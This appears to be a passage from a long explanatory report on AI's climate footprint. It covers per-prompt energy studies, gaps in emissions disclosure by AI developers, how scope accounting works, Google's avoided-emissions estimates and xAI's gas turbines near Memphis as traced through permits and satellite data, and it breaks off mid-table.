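At the median of 0.24 Wh, a billion prompts a day would use roughly 87,600 MWh a year, or 0.2% of Alphabet's electricity. Alphabet's electricity use grew by about 12 million MWh in 2025, so most of that growth must have come from other sources, such as prompts that use more energy than the median, AI in other products, training, cloud customers or services unrelated to AI. Text prompts in one app are a small part of what Google's machines do, and the study doesn't cover images or video.

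### Mistral's life-cycle study

In July 2025 the French developer Mistral published a broader study, a life-cycle assessment of its model Large 2, which covered greenhouse gases, water and the depletion of resources such as metals. A life-cycle assessment follows a product from the manufacture of the hardware through to its use. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* reports that the company worked with ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and the consultancy Carbone 4, and that two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the study.

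ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool* reported totals of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water up to January 2025. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* attributed 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water to training and answering users. Mistral's figures for a single response of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, were 1.14 g of CO2e and 45 mL of water.

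It is unclear what the totals cover. In its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Mistral introduces them as the footprint of "training" the model, then says they apply "after 18 months of usage". But Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so the public had been using it for only six months by January 2025.

Judging by Mistral's published figures, use probably caused less than half of the model's emissions. If all 281,000 cubic metres of water had gone on responses at 45 mL each, Mistral would have produced about 6.2 billion of them. At 1.14 g each, those responses would have emitted about 7,100 tonnes, or 35% of the total. At least 65% must therefore come from training and hardware, unless the total includes emissions from use that the per-response figure leaves out.

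Mistral's response emits about twelve times as much as Google's median prompt, even with Google's electricity counted at the grid average. Much of that gap probably arises because Mistral measured an answer of fixed length from its largest model, while Google reported the median prompt, whichever model served it. The two companies also used different system boundaries, so the gap is poor evidence that Google's models are twelve times as clean.

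Outside specialists were much more involved in Mistral's study than in Google's. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) describes the results as audited and says the data came from large models in operation. According to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*, however, Mistral calls the analysis a rough estimate because the industry has no agreed standards for the calculation.

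### Benchmarks of open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable chips can run the model and measure its electricity use without the company's help. Two projects did this for many models in 2025. AI Energy Score, run by the researchers Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, tests models on identical Nvidia chips, one request at a time. The ML.ENERGY Benchmark uses similar chips but has each one work on many requests at once, as a busy service would.

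Measured energy use per prompt depends heavily on the setup, even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues compared published results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and found that one approach yielded about 580 prompts per kWh (1.7 Wh per prompt) and another about 3,600 (0.28 Wh per prompt). The 1.7 Wh figure presumably comes from handling requests one at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle while it still draws power.

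Most benchmarks also measure only the energy used by the chips, so users have to add an estimate for the rest. AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the host computers and another 20% for the building, which multiplies chip energy by 1.56. Google's measurements imply a factor of 1.72, including idle machines. A common rule of thumb is to double the chip figure. These corrections are close enough that the unmeasured energy isn't the main source of uncertainty.

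The main problem is applying the results to closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish those models' size, how many requests a chip handles together, or how much text the models generate before answering. Each of these can change energy use severalfold. Elsworth and colleagues argue that commercial services are more efficient than benchmarks because they batch requests well and use better-designed models. That is plausible for Google, which designs its own chips, but a closed model could also be much larger than any open one in the test, or write ten pages of reasoning before a one-line reply. The benchmarks could therefore overestimate or underestimate a closed model's energy use.

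Researchers still use open models as stand-ins for closed ones because they have nothing better. Luccioni, now at the Sustainable AI Group, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that her group assesses leading closed models this way: "We're starting with estimates; we're starting with proxies".

The only figures OpenAI has given come from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh and roughly 0.3 mL of water. He did not explain what the figures include. They imply about 0.95 litres of water per kWh, close to what Google's data centres evaporate on site, so the water figure almost certainly excludes water used by power stations. The energy figure is close to an outside estimate of 0.3 Wh by the research group Epoch AI, but that estimate rests on assumptions about the model's size and the chips, so the agreement is only weak evidence that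 Altman's figure is right.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at least publish accounts that outsiders can criticise. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no emissions, made no net-zero pledges and issued no sustainability reports. Anthropic has, however, joined Frontier, the carbon-removal buyers' group. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose share-offering documents mention water scarcity as a business risk but don't address emissions.

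These three companies have made no net-positive claim, so they haven't failed to meet one. But they develop some of the most heavily used models, so their lack of published accounts leaves a gap in any claim about AI as a whole.

Anthropic has made some narrower promises in *Covering electricity price increases*, where it commits to using water-efficient cooling and addressing the environmental impacts of its data centres. These commitments apply directly to sites that partners develop for it. Where it leases space in existing data centres, it says only that it is exploring ways to address its effect on electricity prices. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company on AI safety, law, democracy, prosperity and the sharing of benefits, but has no heading for energy or climate.

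Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the offering drew attention to its power supply. On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the company notes that as a public benefit corporation it must weigh the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct" alongside those of its shareholders. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*, writes that the filing sets out a plan to move towards its own dedicated data centres, and that the company is relying on gas for this expansion and saying little about the climate. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*, also concludes that the company is relying on gas. In September Anthropic reportedly signed a $3.4 billion deal with OnePWR Solutions, a Texas company, for gas-fired engines to power data centres. Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, calls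 it the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI lab.

California's SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their emissions, including those from outside California. The first reports, on scopes 1 and 2, were due on 10 November 2026. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting firm, to measure its footprint, and OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners. Marketplace reported the following week that neither company had produced a carbon report before the deadline.

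The reports may show very little, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing and could class its emissions as scope 3. California planned to require scope 3 reports from 2027, but the day before the first deadline a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violates the right to free speech. The requirement remains on hold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). European rules would require full reporting by 2029, though the EU has delayed and narrowed them.

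### Whose emissions they are

The scope depends on who buys the power and who controls the equipment, so the same servers doing the same work can appear in several places:

| Arrangement | AI developer's accounts | Other company's accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer rents computing from a cloud provider | Scope 3 | Provider's scope 2 |
| Developer runs the data centre and buys grid power | Scope 2 | Power station's scope 1 |
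| Developer runs the data centre and buys power from gas engines that someone else operates | Scope 2 | Engine operator's scope 1 |
| Developer runs the data centre and its own gas engines | Scope 1 | None |

In the first row, two companies count the same tonne. Under the accounting rules, a developer's scope 3 emissions are meant to overlap with its suppliers' emissions, so that both companies have a reason to cut them. The overlap causes no harm as long as both publish their figures and nobody adds them together. But developers and providers don't always publish, and some rented computing is missing from everyone's published accounts.

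Anthropic's use of SpaceX's data centres is an example. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029. Anthropic uses capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres near Memphis, which are powered by gas turbines. SpaceX's offering documents don't address the emissions, and by August Anthropic hadn't published any emissions figures, so the footprints the two companies had disclosed added up to zero.

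Computing that Anthropic rents from Google is included in Alphabet's accounts but can't be identified there. The newsletter puts the Google deal at more than a gigawatt of capacity. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million MWh, a fifth of the electricity Alphabet used in 2025. At Alphabet's average emission factors, that would emit about 3.0 Mt (location-based) or 0.6 Mt (market-based). The difference comes from Google's clean-energy contracts, and both companies can benefit from it. Google Cloud's *Release notes* explain that the market-based figures it gives customers include the effect of Google's own clean-energy purchases. If a developer then advertises that its models run on clean power, and Google advertises that it matches 100% of its electricity, the public hears two claims based on the same purchases.

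A developer that rents all its computing could also make a claim that is accurate but almost meaningless. Suppose it uses 5 million MWh a year in other companies' data centres, and its own offices emit 3,000 tonnes. At 348 g per kWh, the rented computing emits 1.74 Mt. If the developer bought 3,000 carbon credits, it could call its operations carbon neutral in Meta's sense of the term, because the credits would fully cover its scope 1 and 2 emissions. They would cover less than 0.2% of the total from its offices and rented computing. An auditor could check such a claim and find nothing wrong with it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done this.

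Emissions from training are even harder to divide. A developer might train a model on one provider's chips, serve it from another's, and sell access through a third company's app. The three could divide the training emissions by tokens, revenue or expected number of users. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standard way to measure these emissions. The share per prompt also depends on how long people keep using the model. Mistral's 20,400 tonnes would add about 1.1 g to each of 18 billion responses, roughly doubling its figure for a response, or 10 g to each of 2 billion.

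As Anthropic shifts work from rented servers to dedicated data centres it controls, emissions will move from scope 3, which California can't currently make it report, into scopes 1 and 2, which it must report. Its reported footprint could then rise steeply in a year when the emissions from its computing barely changed.

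## Estimates of the emissions AI is said to prevent

The strongest net-positive claim is that AI saves more emissions than it causes. Even with a complete record of what AI emits, verifying this claim requires an estimate of what users would have emitted without the product.

### From one driver to three million tonnes

Most estimates of avoided emissions come down to one formula:

*Avoided emissions = number of uses × (emissions expected without the product − emissions with it) × the company's share of the credit*

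Google's *AI for sustainability* explains how the company estimates the emissions prevented by fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps. When a driver asks for directions, Google predicts how much fuel the car would burn on each route. If the route that uses the least fuel takes only slightly longer than the fastest one, Google recommends it. For drivers who follow the suggestion, Google estimates the fuel saved by subtracting the fuel for that route from the fuel it predicts they would have burned on the fastest one. It then adjusts for the mix of vehicles on the road and for the emissions from producing the fuel.

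Suppose the fastest route to work takes 20 minutes and 2.0 litres of petrol, and another takes 21 minutes and 1.8 litres. An AI system suggests the slower route, and the driver takes it. Petrol emits roughly 2.9 kg of CO2e per litre, including fuel production, so the suggestion saves about 0.6 kg if the driver would otherwise have taken the fastest route, and nothing if the driver would have taken the slower one anyway.

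| Without the suggestion, the driver would have | Petrol (litres) | Saving (kg of CO2e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taken the fastest route | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| Taken a familiar route | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| Taken the thrifty route anyway | 1.8 | 0 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | −5.2 |

Google uses the top row for every driver, which is reasonable because the app would presumably have suggested the fastest route otherwise. But some drivers know the area and would have ignored the app. Google estimates that the total savings for 2025 were over 3 Mt, which would take about five billion trips like this one. If half of the drivers on those trips would have taken the familiar route, the total would fall by a quarter.

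Google describes the result as a central value within a range of possible outcomes, and adds that nobody has independently verified it.

How the credit is shared matters little for routing, because few others could claim the saving. It matters much more for Google's Solar API, a service that gives solar installers the shape and shading of individual roofs. Google counts the buildings that received a solar permit within six months of being looked up, and uses past conversion rates for look-ups before 2023. It then estimates the emissions prevented by all the electricity from those panels and credits them to the service. But many installers probably already had an interested customer and could have sent someone to measure the roof. The service saved them a trip and perhaps won them some sales.

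Google applies a stricter rule to water benefits. When several funders pay for a restoration project, it counts only its own share of the benefit, according to its *2025 Environmental Report* (2025).

### What is in the 41 million tonnes

Google's estimate of 41 Mt for 2025 covers nine products. A year earlier it claimed 26 Mt for five products and published a figure for each.

| Product | What it does | Claimed cut in 2024 (Mt) | Share |
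| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Earth Pro | Provides maps and images for planning wind and solar farms | More than 15 | 56% |
| Nest thermostats | Adjust heating and cooling to a household's habits | 8.4 | 31% |
| Fuel-efficient routing | Suggests routes that use less fuel | 2.7 | 10% |
| Solar API | Gives installers data on roofs | 0.6 | 2% |
| Green Light | Helps cities time their traffic lights | 0.003 | 0.01% |

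(The parts add up to slightly more than 26 Mt.) Google Earth Pro and a thermostat account for almost nine-tenths of the claim. Google's 2025 report describes how wind and solar developers use Google Earth Pro to check flood plains, wildlife habitats and old images of a site, but doesn't mention AI there.

The Google Earth figure is also surprisingly large. If each MWh of wind or solar power prevents 0.4 tonnes of emissions, 15 Mt corresponds to 37.5 million MWh, about as much electricity as Microsoft uses worldwide in a year. The full 15 Mt can be attributed to the program only if developers would have built none of these wind and solar farms without it. Most would presumably have used other maps and built the same farms a little later or a little less well.

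The thermostat estimate is better supported. Google takes the savings rates from studies of real homes in the United States and Britain, and applies them to the actual hours that Nest thermostats ran heating and cooling. It assumes that users turned on the energy-saving features, and extends the rates to homes worldwide. It also counts every thermostat in use since 2011. A household that bought one in 2012 still adds to the total for 2025, although without Nest it might by now have bought another company's smart thermostat.

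Google estimates that in 2025 routing prevented over 3 Mt of emissions, the Solar API over 1.3 Mt, Green Light over 13,000 tonnes and a project to avoid aircraft contrails about 3,000 tonnes. These total 4.3 Mt, roughly a tenth of the 41 Mt total. Google's cumulative figures for Nest imply that the thermostats saved about 28 billion kWh in 2025, or 9.4 Mt at the previous year's emission rate. That leaves about 27 Mt for Google Earth and three new entries on the list, which are Waymo, alternative route suggestions and an energy project called Ignite Energy Access.

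Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, probably accounts for little of the emissions AI is said to prevent, but its method relies on a debatable counterfactual. Waymo assumes that every passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary ride-hailing car. It sets that car's emissions at California's target for ride-hailing fleets, which was 207 g of carbon dioxide per passenger-mile in 2025, and assumes 1.5 passengers. By this method, a ten-mile ride avoids 3.1 kg, so avoiding 1 Mt would take more than 300 million such rides.

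Waymo counts its rides as zero-emission because its electric cars have no exhaust. Suppose a car drives 15 miles, including the trip to fetch the passenger, and uses 0.4 kWh a mile. At the average emission rate of the grids Google uses, generating that electricity would emit about 2.1 kg and cancel two-thirds of the saving. Waymo could fairly object that it buys renewable power where it can, and that its method also ignores the emissions from producing petrol for the car the ride replaces. But the ride saves no emissions if the passenger would otherwise have taken the bus or walked.

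Waymo's method is better than most because it uses California's target, which falls every year and reaches zero in 2030, so the same ride will eventually earn no credit. Google could similarly reduce the credit it claims for smart thermostats as they become normal.

The products with the best measurements, Green Light and contrail avoidance, contribute the least, together making up 0.04% of the 41 Mt. For Green Light, Google models emissions from the movements of real vehicles over at least three weeks before and three weeks after a city changes its lights. For contrails, it ran a trial with American Airlines on 2,400 scheduled transatlantic flights. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports that planes that successfully followed the avoidance plans formed contrails 62% less often than a control group. Those planes may have had easier routes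 or weather than the ones that couldn't follow their plans, so the 62% could be too high. Still, the trial compared real flights, and the 2025 report describes nothing similar for Google Earth.

### Three times, twice or 1.3 times

The ratio of roughly three that Brandt gives uses Google's ambition-based footprint. The full footprint that Ernst & Young reviewed gives lower ratios.

| Footprint | 2024 (Mt) | Ratio, 26 Mt avoided | 2025 (Mt) | Ratio, 41 Mt avoided |
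| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition-based | 11.5 | 2.3 | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| Full, market-based | 15.2 | 1.7 | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| Full, location-based | 23.4 | 1.1 | 31.2 | 1.3 |

The 2024 footprints are those Google first reported. The bottom row is preferable here because it uses the location-based footprint, which avoids a possible double count. Google buys power from wind and solar farms, and wind and solar developers use Google Earth. If Google has a contract with a farm whose developer planned it in Google Earth, the same electricity could both lower the market-based footprint and raise the avoided emissions.

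Every ratio in the table is above one, and all three rose in 2025. But the longer list of products makes the two years hard to compare. Routing, thermostats, roof data and traffic lights together added only about 2 Mt to the claimed total. The remaining 12 or 13 Mt of growth came from Google Earth and the new entries, and it's unclear how much of that was additional emissions prevented rather than a change in what Google counted.

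It is also doubtful whether these two numbers should be divided. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) warned that estimating the effect of other people's actions would be "fundamentally different from measuring a corporate carbon footprint". In April 2025 Google (2025) published principles for such estimates, which draw on existing guidance and are not a new method. The principles may make the estimates more consistent, but they can't make them as precise as a footprint built from meter readings and invoices. The best-documented parts of such a footprint may be wrong by a few percent, while the estimate for Google Earth could be several times too high or too low.

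### Whether the savings needed the new data centres

Even if the 41 Mt figure were exactly right, it wouldn't show that the AI build-out had offset its own emissions, because much of the saving comes from software that doesn't need the build-out. Nest thermostats, for example, have been saving energy since 2011 and would still do so if Google had never trained a chatbot.

To be net positive, the build-out has to prevent more emissions than it added. Google's location-based footprint grew by about 17 Mt, from 14.1 Mt in 2019 to 31.2 Mt in 2025. Routing, roof data, traffic lights and contrails save 4.3 Mt by Google's own estimates, a quarter of that growth. Google would have to find the other 13 Mt in savings that would not exist without the new data centres. Some of those savings may exist, since better models could have improved the older products too. AI also did not cause all of the growth,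 so 17 Mt is too high a bar. Even so, comparing added savings with added emissions is a much harder test than dividing 41 by 14.5.

Other companies may also be claiming the same avoided emissions. Suppose a wind farm prevents 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year from gas plants. The turbine maker, the bank that lent the money, the technology company that buys the power and the supplier of the mapping software could each report 100,000 tonnes avoided. Each report might look sensible alone, but together they would add up to 400,000 tonnes. Scope 3 accounting also counts the same emissions more than once, but it does so by making two companies responsible for one harm, whereas overlapping claims of avoided emissions let several companies use one benefit to excuse their own harm.

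### The evidence behind 154 claims

Google publishes more about its estimates than many others who say AI will help the climate. For *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the independent climate and energy analyst Ketan Joshi collected 154 of the most prominent claims of this kind from companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions such as the International Energy Agency (IEA). Joshi recorded which type of AI each claim referred to and what evidence came with it.

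Only 26% of the claims (about 40) cited published academic research. Another 38% (about 59) relied on weaker sources, such as company websites, and 36% (about 55) cited no evidence.

*Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, published by Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition that helped commission the review, summarises the result as 74% of claims being "unproven". That goes further than the data, because Joshi recorded what people cited, not whether they were right. A company web page can describe a good trial, and an academic paper can contain only a forecast. The percentages also count every claim equally, whether it concerns a few thousand tonnes or several billion.

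Most of the claimed benefits came from what Joshi calls "traditional" AI, meaning smaller models that do one narrow job, such as classifying images. Joshi attributes most of the growth in electricity use to generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request and includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The review found no case in which a consumer generative system had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

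Google's list fits this pattern, since none of its nine products is a chatbot. A company that says "AI" saves more emissions than it causes may be comparing the savings from thermostats and route planning with a footprint that is growing for different reasons.

However, in *AI That Helps the Climate Is Very Different From AI That Consumes* (Jungblut, 2026), Joshi acknowledges having found no reliable figures for how much energy traditional AI uses, and assumes that it isn't massive. This assumption is plausible for a thermostat, but less obviously so for the systems that rank advertisements or recommend videos to billions of people.

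The two types are also getting harder to tell apart. Vahdat and colleagues, all of Google, describe a version of Google Earth that combines older prediction models with Gemini. According to theheartoftech, in *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google's sister company Tapestry has worked with the American grid operator PJM to build an AI agent that screens part of a power plant's application to connect in under ten minutes. If the agent gets wind farms connected sooner, newer AI would deserve some of the credit. Such benefits would arrive late and be hard to trace, so the lack of a verified example in early 2026 is only moderate evidence against them.

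The review's sponsors had an interest in its conclusions. They include CAAD, Friends of the Earth US, Stand.earth, the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation and Beyond Fossil Fuels, which wants European power stations to stop burning gas by 2035. But Joshi has put the raw data online, so anyone who disagrees with the coding can redo it.

### Projections in billions of tonnes

The largest estimates are forecasts for the whole economy. In a 2025 paper, the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes (Gt) a year by 2035 in three sectors: power, food and transport. Vahdat and colleagues report that the same paper estimates the extra emissions from data centres and AI at 0.4 to 1.6 Gt. They also cite the IEA, which expects electricity for data centres to add 0.3 to 0.5 Gt a year by 2035.

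Google's *2024 Environmental Report* (2024) also repeats a projection Google made with the consultancy BCG that AI could help cut 5–10% of the world's emissions by 2030. The world emits more than 50 Gt a year, so that would be a cut of at least 2.5 to 5 Gt. Google's current estimate for its own products is 0.041 Gt.

These projections estimate how far emissions would fall if grid operators, farmers, carmakers and drivers adopted the technology and acted on its advice. The extra emissions from AI don't depend on that cooperation, because they come from data centres that companies are already building. One way to compare the two is to calculate what share of the projected cut would offset the extra emissions.

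| Extra emissions in 2035 | Share needed if the potential is 3.2 Gt | Share needed if it is 5.4 Gt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 Gt (IEA, low) | 9% | 6% |
| 0.5 Gt (IEA, high) | 16% | 9% |
| 1.6 Gt (Stern and colleagues, high) | 50% | 30% |

By the IEA's figures, AI could prevent more emissions than it causes even if only a sixth of the hoped-for savings happened. This is a serious argument in AI's favour that doesn't depend on Google's accounting. But if AI's extra emissions match the highest estimate, half of the lower estimate of potential savings would have to happen to offset them, and few technologies spread that fast through farming or power grids. The IEA's range also covers only the electricity that data centres use, so it leaves out emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, which are a large part of the technology companies' footprints.

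The savings would partly overlap with those from climate policy. If a government bans petrol cars and AI helps engineers design a better battery, the emissions avoided by the electric cars that follow could be credited to both. A forecast whose baseline assumes weak climate policy will therefore show larger savings from AI.

The 41 Mt is about 4% of Google's own target of 1 Gt a year by 2030. More reductions can now count towards that target, because in 2020 it covered only cities and local governments that Google helped, and in 2023 Google added individuals and other partners. Vahdat and colleagues concede that a net-positive outcome "isn't an inherent trait of the technology".

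### Uses that raise emissions

Google's total adds up the emissions cut by nine products without subtracting any increases, some of which would come from the same products. When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which economists call rebound. The routing estimate compares two routes for the same trip, so it can't detect extra trips that people make because driving has become cheaper. If the app cuts the fuel used per mile by 10%, drivers would have to cover about 11% more miles to cancel the saving. A rebound that large is unlikely from such a small change in cost, but a smaller one would still reduce the benefit. Driverless taxis probably carry a greater risk, because they can replace bus journeys and encourage new trips.

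Google warned in its 2023 report that cutting emissions in one area can increase them in another, that such effects are difficult to control for, and that estimates have to take them into account. Neither the routing method nor Waymo's adjusts for extra travel.

Efficiency gains in AI itself may also be subject to rebound. Google's electricity use kept growing while the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell steeply. Google would have expanded anyway, so this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, but it shows that using less energy per prompt doesn't guarantee lower total electricity use.

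Other increases come from customers. Joshi points out that fossil fuel companies use AI to speed up exploration and extract more. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the 41 Mt that Google's nine products are supposed to save is roughly what 95 million barrels a year would emit, or 260,000 a day. The world burns about 100 million barrels a day, so AI tools would cancel that saving if they raised oil consumption by about 0.26%.

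This calculation needs the same scrutiny as Google's. If AI helps one company pump an extra barrel, prices fall slightly and some other producer pumps less, so only part of that barrel adds to consumption. Cheaper extraction can also mean less energy wasted at the well. A careful estimate of the added emissions might be much smaller than the oil companies' extra output suggests, but leaving them out amounts to assuming they are zero.

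Joshi also lists effects that don't appear in any technology company's footprint. American utilities now cite data centre demand as a reason to keep coal plants open. Data centres also compete for batteries, wind turbines and grid connections that could otherwise serve homes and electric cars. These are counterfactual claims too, and the utilities may have had other reasons to keep the coal plants open.

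### What a fair test would compare

A fair test of the AI build-out would compare the world as it is with one in which companies had stopped expanding their AI systems at some earlier date, say 2022. Both worlds would have Nest thermostats and Google Earth, so most of the savings from those products would cancel out. The test would then weigh the extra savings from newer AI against the extra emissions from chips, buildings, electricity and any coal plants that stayed open. It would count AI's contribution to oil production and extra driving in the same way as its contribution to solar panels.

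Nobody can run that experiment, so the answer would have to come from models and be given as a range. The comparison is much easier for individual products. Theheartoftech reports that the computing for Google's contrail forecasts emitted 380 tonnes in 2025, compared with about 3,000 tonnes avoided. If the 380 tonnes comes mostly from electricity and accounts for Google's clean-power contracts, the grid-average figure would be about 2,000 tonnes, which is still less than the amount avoided. Google could publish both figures for the other eight products.

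A developer of routing software could run an experiment, withholding the fuel-saving suggestions from a randomly chosen tenth of drivers for a few months and then comparing the two groups' total fuel use per person, including trips made without the app. Odometer readings and fuel receipts from volunteers would be enough for a first attempt. The comparison would account for drivers who would have found the fuel-saving route anyway and for any extra miles people drove because each mile took less fuel.

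## Permits, satellite images and official registers

xAI publishes no emissions accounts and doesn't claim to give back more than it takes, so an auditor would have nothing to check. Yet a good deal is known about the gas turbines that power its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, because lawyers, journalists, regulators and atmospheric scientists have counted them, filmed them and measured their exhaust. The same kinds of evidence can test companies that do make net-positive claims.

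### Counting turbines from the air

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, began installing turbines at its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in mid-2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), a legal nonprofit, wrote to the county health department that August. Its lawyers had counted the turbines in commercial satellite images and read the model of the larger ones from the edge of the property. They couldn't identify the 14 smaller ones, which made their emissions hard to estimate.

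xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. According to the timeline in Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, aerial photographs that April showed 35 on the site. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running. The lawyers then commissioned thermal images, which distinguish hot exhaust from idle machines, and these showed more than 30 in operation. The timeline is the work of lawyers who have since sued xAI, but it is much easier to dispute their commentary than their photographs. The county permitted 15 turbines in July 2025, and by the lawyers' account xAI removed the others.

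That month an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought a former power-station site in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. MZX Tech asked the state whether it could run portable turbines there while it built a permanent plant. Four days later Whitlock, who heads the state's air division, exempted the turbines from permits in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), on the understanding that each would stay on its trailer and leave within twelve months. Whitlock also urged the company to limit its pollution.

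A turbine exempt from permitting doesn't appear in a permit register, so anyone relying on the register would have concluded that Southaven had no power plant. For Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, journalists flew a thermal camera over the site in late January 2026 and filmed 15 of its 27 turbines running. State records they obtained showed that 18 had been in use since at least November. A thermal image covers one moment, so it can miss turbines that ran the day before, and it doesn't measure how much gas they burned.

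The fleet then grew quickly. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) took its count from court filings, and Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) relied on emails between regulators and xAI's representatives that Reuters obtained. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* gives the regulators' count.

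| Date | Turbines on site | Where the count comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | 27 | Floodlight |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings, in Route Fifty |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails, in Stanciuc |
| Late July 2026 | 69 | State regulators, in Gaffney |

Stanciuc's headline is a little unfair. xAI's figure of 27 dates from January, when Floodlight also counted 27. The records show that the figure quickly went out of date, but not that it was false when xAI gave it.

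### The dispute over permits

xAI has argued throughout that the turbines need no permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in January 2026 that even portable turbines do, but Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight that this hadn't changed the position under state rules. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that the Southern Environmental Law Center represents, sued in April. Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* sets out the company's reply: states have the main responsibility for air quality, and the law that lets private groups sue polluters is unconstitutional. The Justice Department also asked the court to end the case, and a Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary models able to support national-security work.

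The court refused the government's request on 19 October 2026 and xAI's on 30 October. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Judge Debra Brown ruled that the plant isn't exempt as a "mobile source" under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that this didn't bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't shut down the turbines or impose a penalty. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

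A separate permit covers the 41 permanent turbines that are meant to replace the temporary ones. The state granted it in March, and its permit board upheld it after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). So in late 2026 the company has a permit for the plant it is still building but not for most of the turbines it is running.

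In July, SpaceXAI said that removing the temporary fleet would take a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. Fourteen of the temporary turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Under the schedule the company agreed with the state, the authorisations for these turbines all expire at the end of 2026, while most of the turbines without SCR can stay until some time between March and July 2027. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, calculate that the average emission rate of the authorised fleet will therefore rise by about 16% in January 2027.

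### Measuring exhaust from orbit

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Satellites can detect one of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, by how it absorbs sunlight. NASA's TEMPO instrument maps it over most of North America every daylight hour.

Qiang and colleagues compared satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the Southaven turbines with those 10 to 20 km away, on the same days and hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Between April and July 2026, the extra nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half the area's earlier average. A second satellite also detected the rise. Among 656 urban locations in the United States, no other had deviated as far from its own past levels in any year since 2020.

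They then looked for other causes. The rise followed the wind and grew as the company added turbines without SCR. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they reported to explain it. Construction at the site was already under way in mid-2025, before the turbines arrived, but the satellites detected no significant change then. This is strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase. The explanation can also be tested, because the excess should fall clearly once the turbines without SCR are gone.

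The amount the turbines emit is far less certain. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated it directly from TEMPO images. They averaged two weeks of images at a time, rotating each to align the wind direction so that the plume stood out. They subtracted the city's usual pollution, measured before the turbines arrived, then added up the nitrogen dioxide across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed. They checked the method on seven power stations with meters in their chimneys. Its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they multiplied the Southaven result by that factor.

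Qiang and colleagues instead made an engineering estimate from the turbine models and their running hours, and compared it with the gas that a pipeline company had scheduled for delivery. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution* gives two annual totals for the July count of 59 turbines, one based on xAI's emission data and one by an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group. The table converts all figures to kilograms per hour.

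| Basis of the figure | NOx (kg per hour) |
| --- | --- |
| Limits in the permit for the 41 permanent turbines | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues, turbine models and running hours, April to July | 216 |
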